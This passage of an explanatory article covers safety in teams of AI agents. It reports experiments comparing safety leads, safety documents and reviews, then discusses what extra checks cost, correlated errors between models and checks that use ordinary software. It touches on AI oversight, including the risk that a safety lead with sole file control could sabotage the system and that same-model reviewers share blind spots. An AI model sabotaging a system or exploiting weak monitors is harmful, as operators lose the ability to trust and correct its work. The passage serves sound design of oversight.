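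The researchers then tried other ways of organising the team. In one, the manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement over the basic team across the five models, which made about 30 attempts at each arrangement.

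| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Gain in recommendations free of misinformation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead worked well on the sepsis job but had no clear effect on the recommender unless the team also had the document. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis data but only 16% in the recommender data, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the changes in safety. The explanation based on agents' behaviour is less certain, because the researchers only observed that behaviour,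 and the model that labelled it had access to the outcome of each attempt.

Reviews by dedicated agents, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager was enough. Dividing a job and adding a check to each part can leave nobody responsible for whether the parts work safely together.

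A safety lead that can change any file has the kind of sole control that separation of duties is meant to prevent. If the lead runs on the same model as the other agents, it also shares their blind spots. An operator worried about sabotage could instead let the lead test the system and block its release, but have others make the changes. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement, or a lead running on a different model. In a third job, writing consulting proposals, they did test a more independent role, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. Adding this lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent.

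### What an extra check costs

Extra checks use computing time and can delay the work. When a programmer needs a reviewer's approval to finish, each round of corrections means another wait. A safety document delays all eight programmers, because the manager has to write it before assigning their tasks. A safety lead can test the complete system only after the others have built their parts, and any faults found then have to be fixed and the system tested again.

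The formula for joint failures roughly estimates the value of an extra check. Suppose one invoice in 100 is false, each false invoice that gets through costs $1,000, and the first agent misses 2% of them. A second copy of that agent, with a correlation of 0.5, would save about 10 cents per invoice. An equally accurate model with a correlation of 0.25 would save about 15 cents, so it is worth paying up to 5 cents more per check to use that model instead. A third copy of the original agent would save only about 0.2 cents.

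A delay matters little if a payment is not due for a week, but it may matter a great deal in a hospital. Operators can shorten it by running several checks at once, without using more computing. They can also save time and money by checking large or irreversible payments first and checking only a sample of the rest.

Safer decisions can be expensive. In the sepsis experiment, the safety lead's gain of 26.4 points meant catching about seven more of 28 patients. Treating them instead of discharging them added at least $260 per patient, averaged over all 100 patients. Treating additional patients who did not have sepsis would raise the cost further.

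### Checks that do not depend on a model

Using a different model does not help if both models lack the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about code review. Without a description of what the program is supposed to do, even a reviewing model from another company can only check whether the code is consistent with itself, and may not notice that it does the wrong job.

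The Osaka court reached a similar conclusion about Daiwa, whose inspectors had failed to confirm its securities directly with Bankers Trust. For an agent that pays invoices, the equivalent check is whether the warehouse's own record shows that the goods arrived.

Ordinary software can also take over some of the duties. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios and review one another's work. It warns that if all the agents run on one model, shared errors could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and mixing the agents with programs that calculate portfolios without a language model. A payment system could similarly use a simple program to enforce a spending limit and reject duplicate invoices.

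In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose dividing power among agents, software and people. Agents would debate and vote on rules, which they would write as programs on a public blockchain. Software would carry out the work under those rules, and people would judge disputes and answer for the agents they own. Anyone could read the rules, even without understanding how the agents had reached them. But if most of the voting agents ran on the same model, they could all overlook the same flaw in a rule, so a large majority would be weak evidence that the rule was sound.
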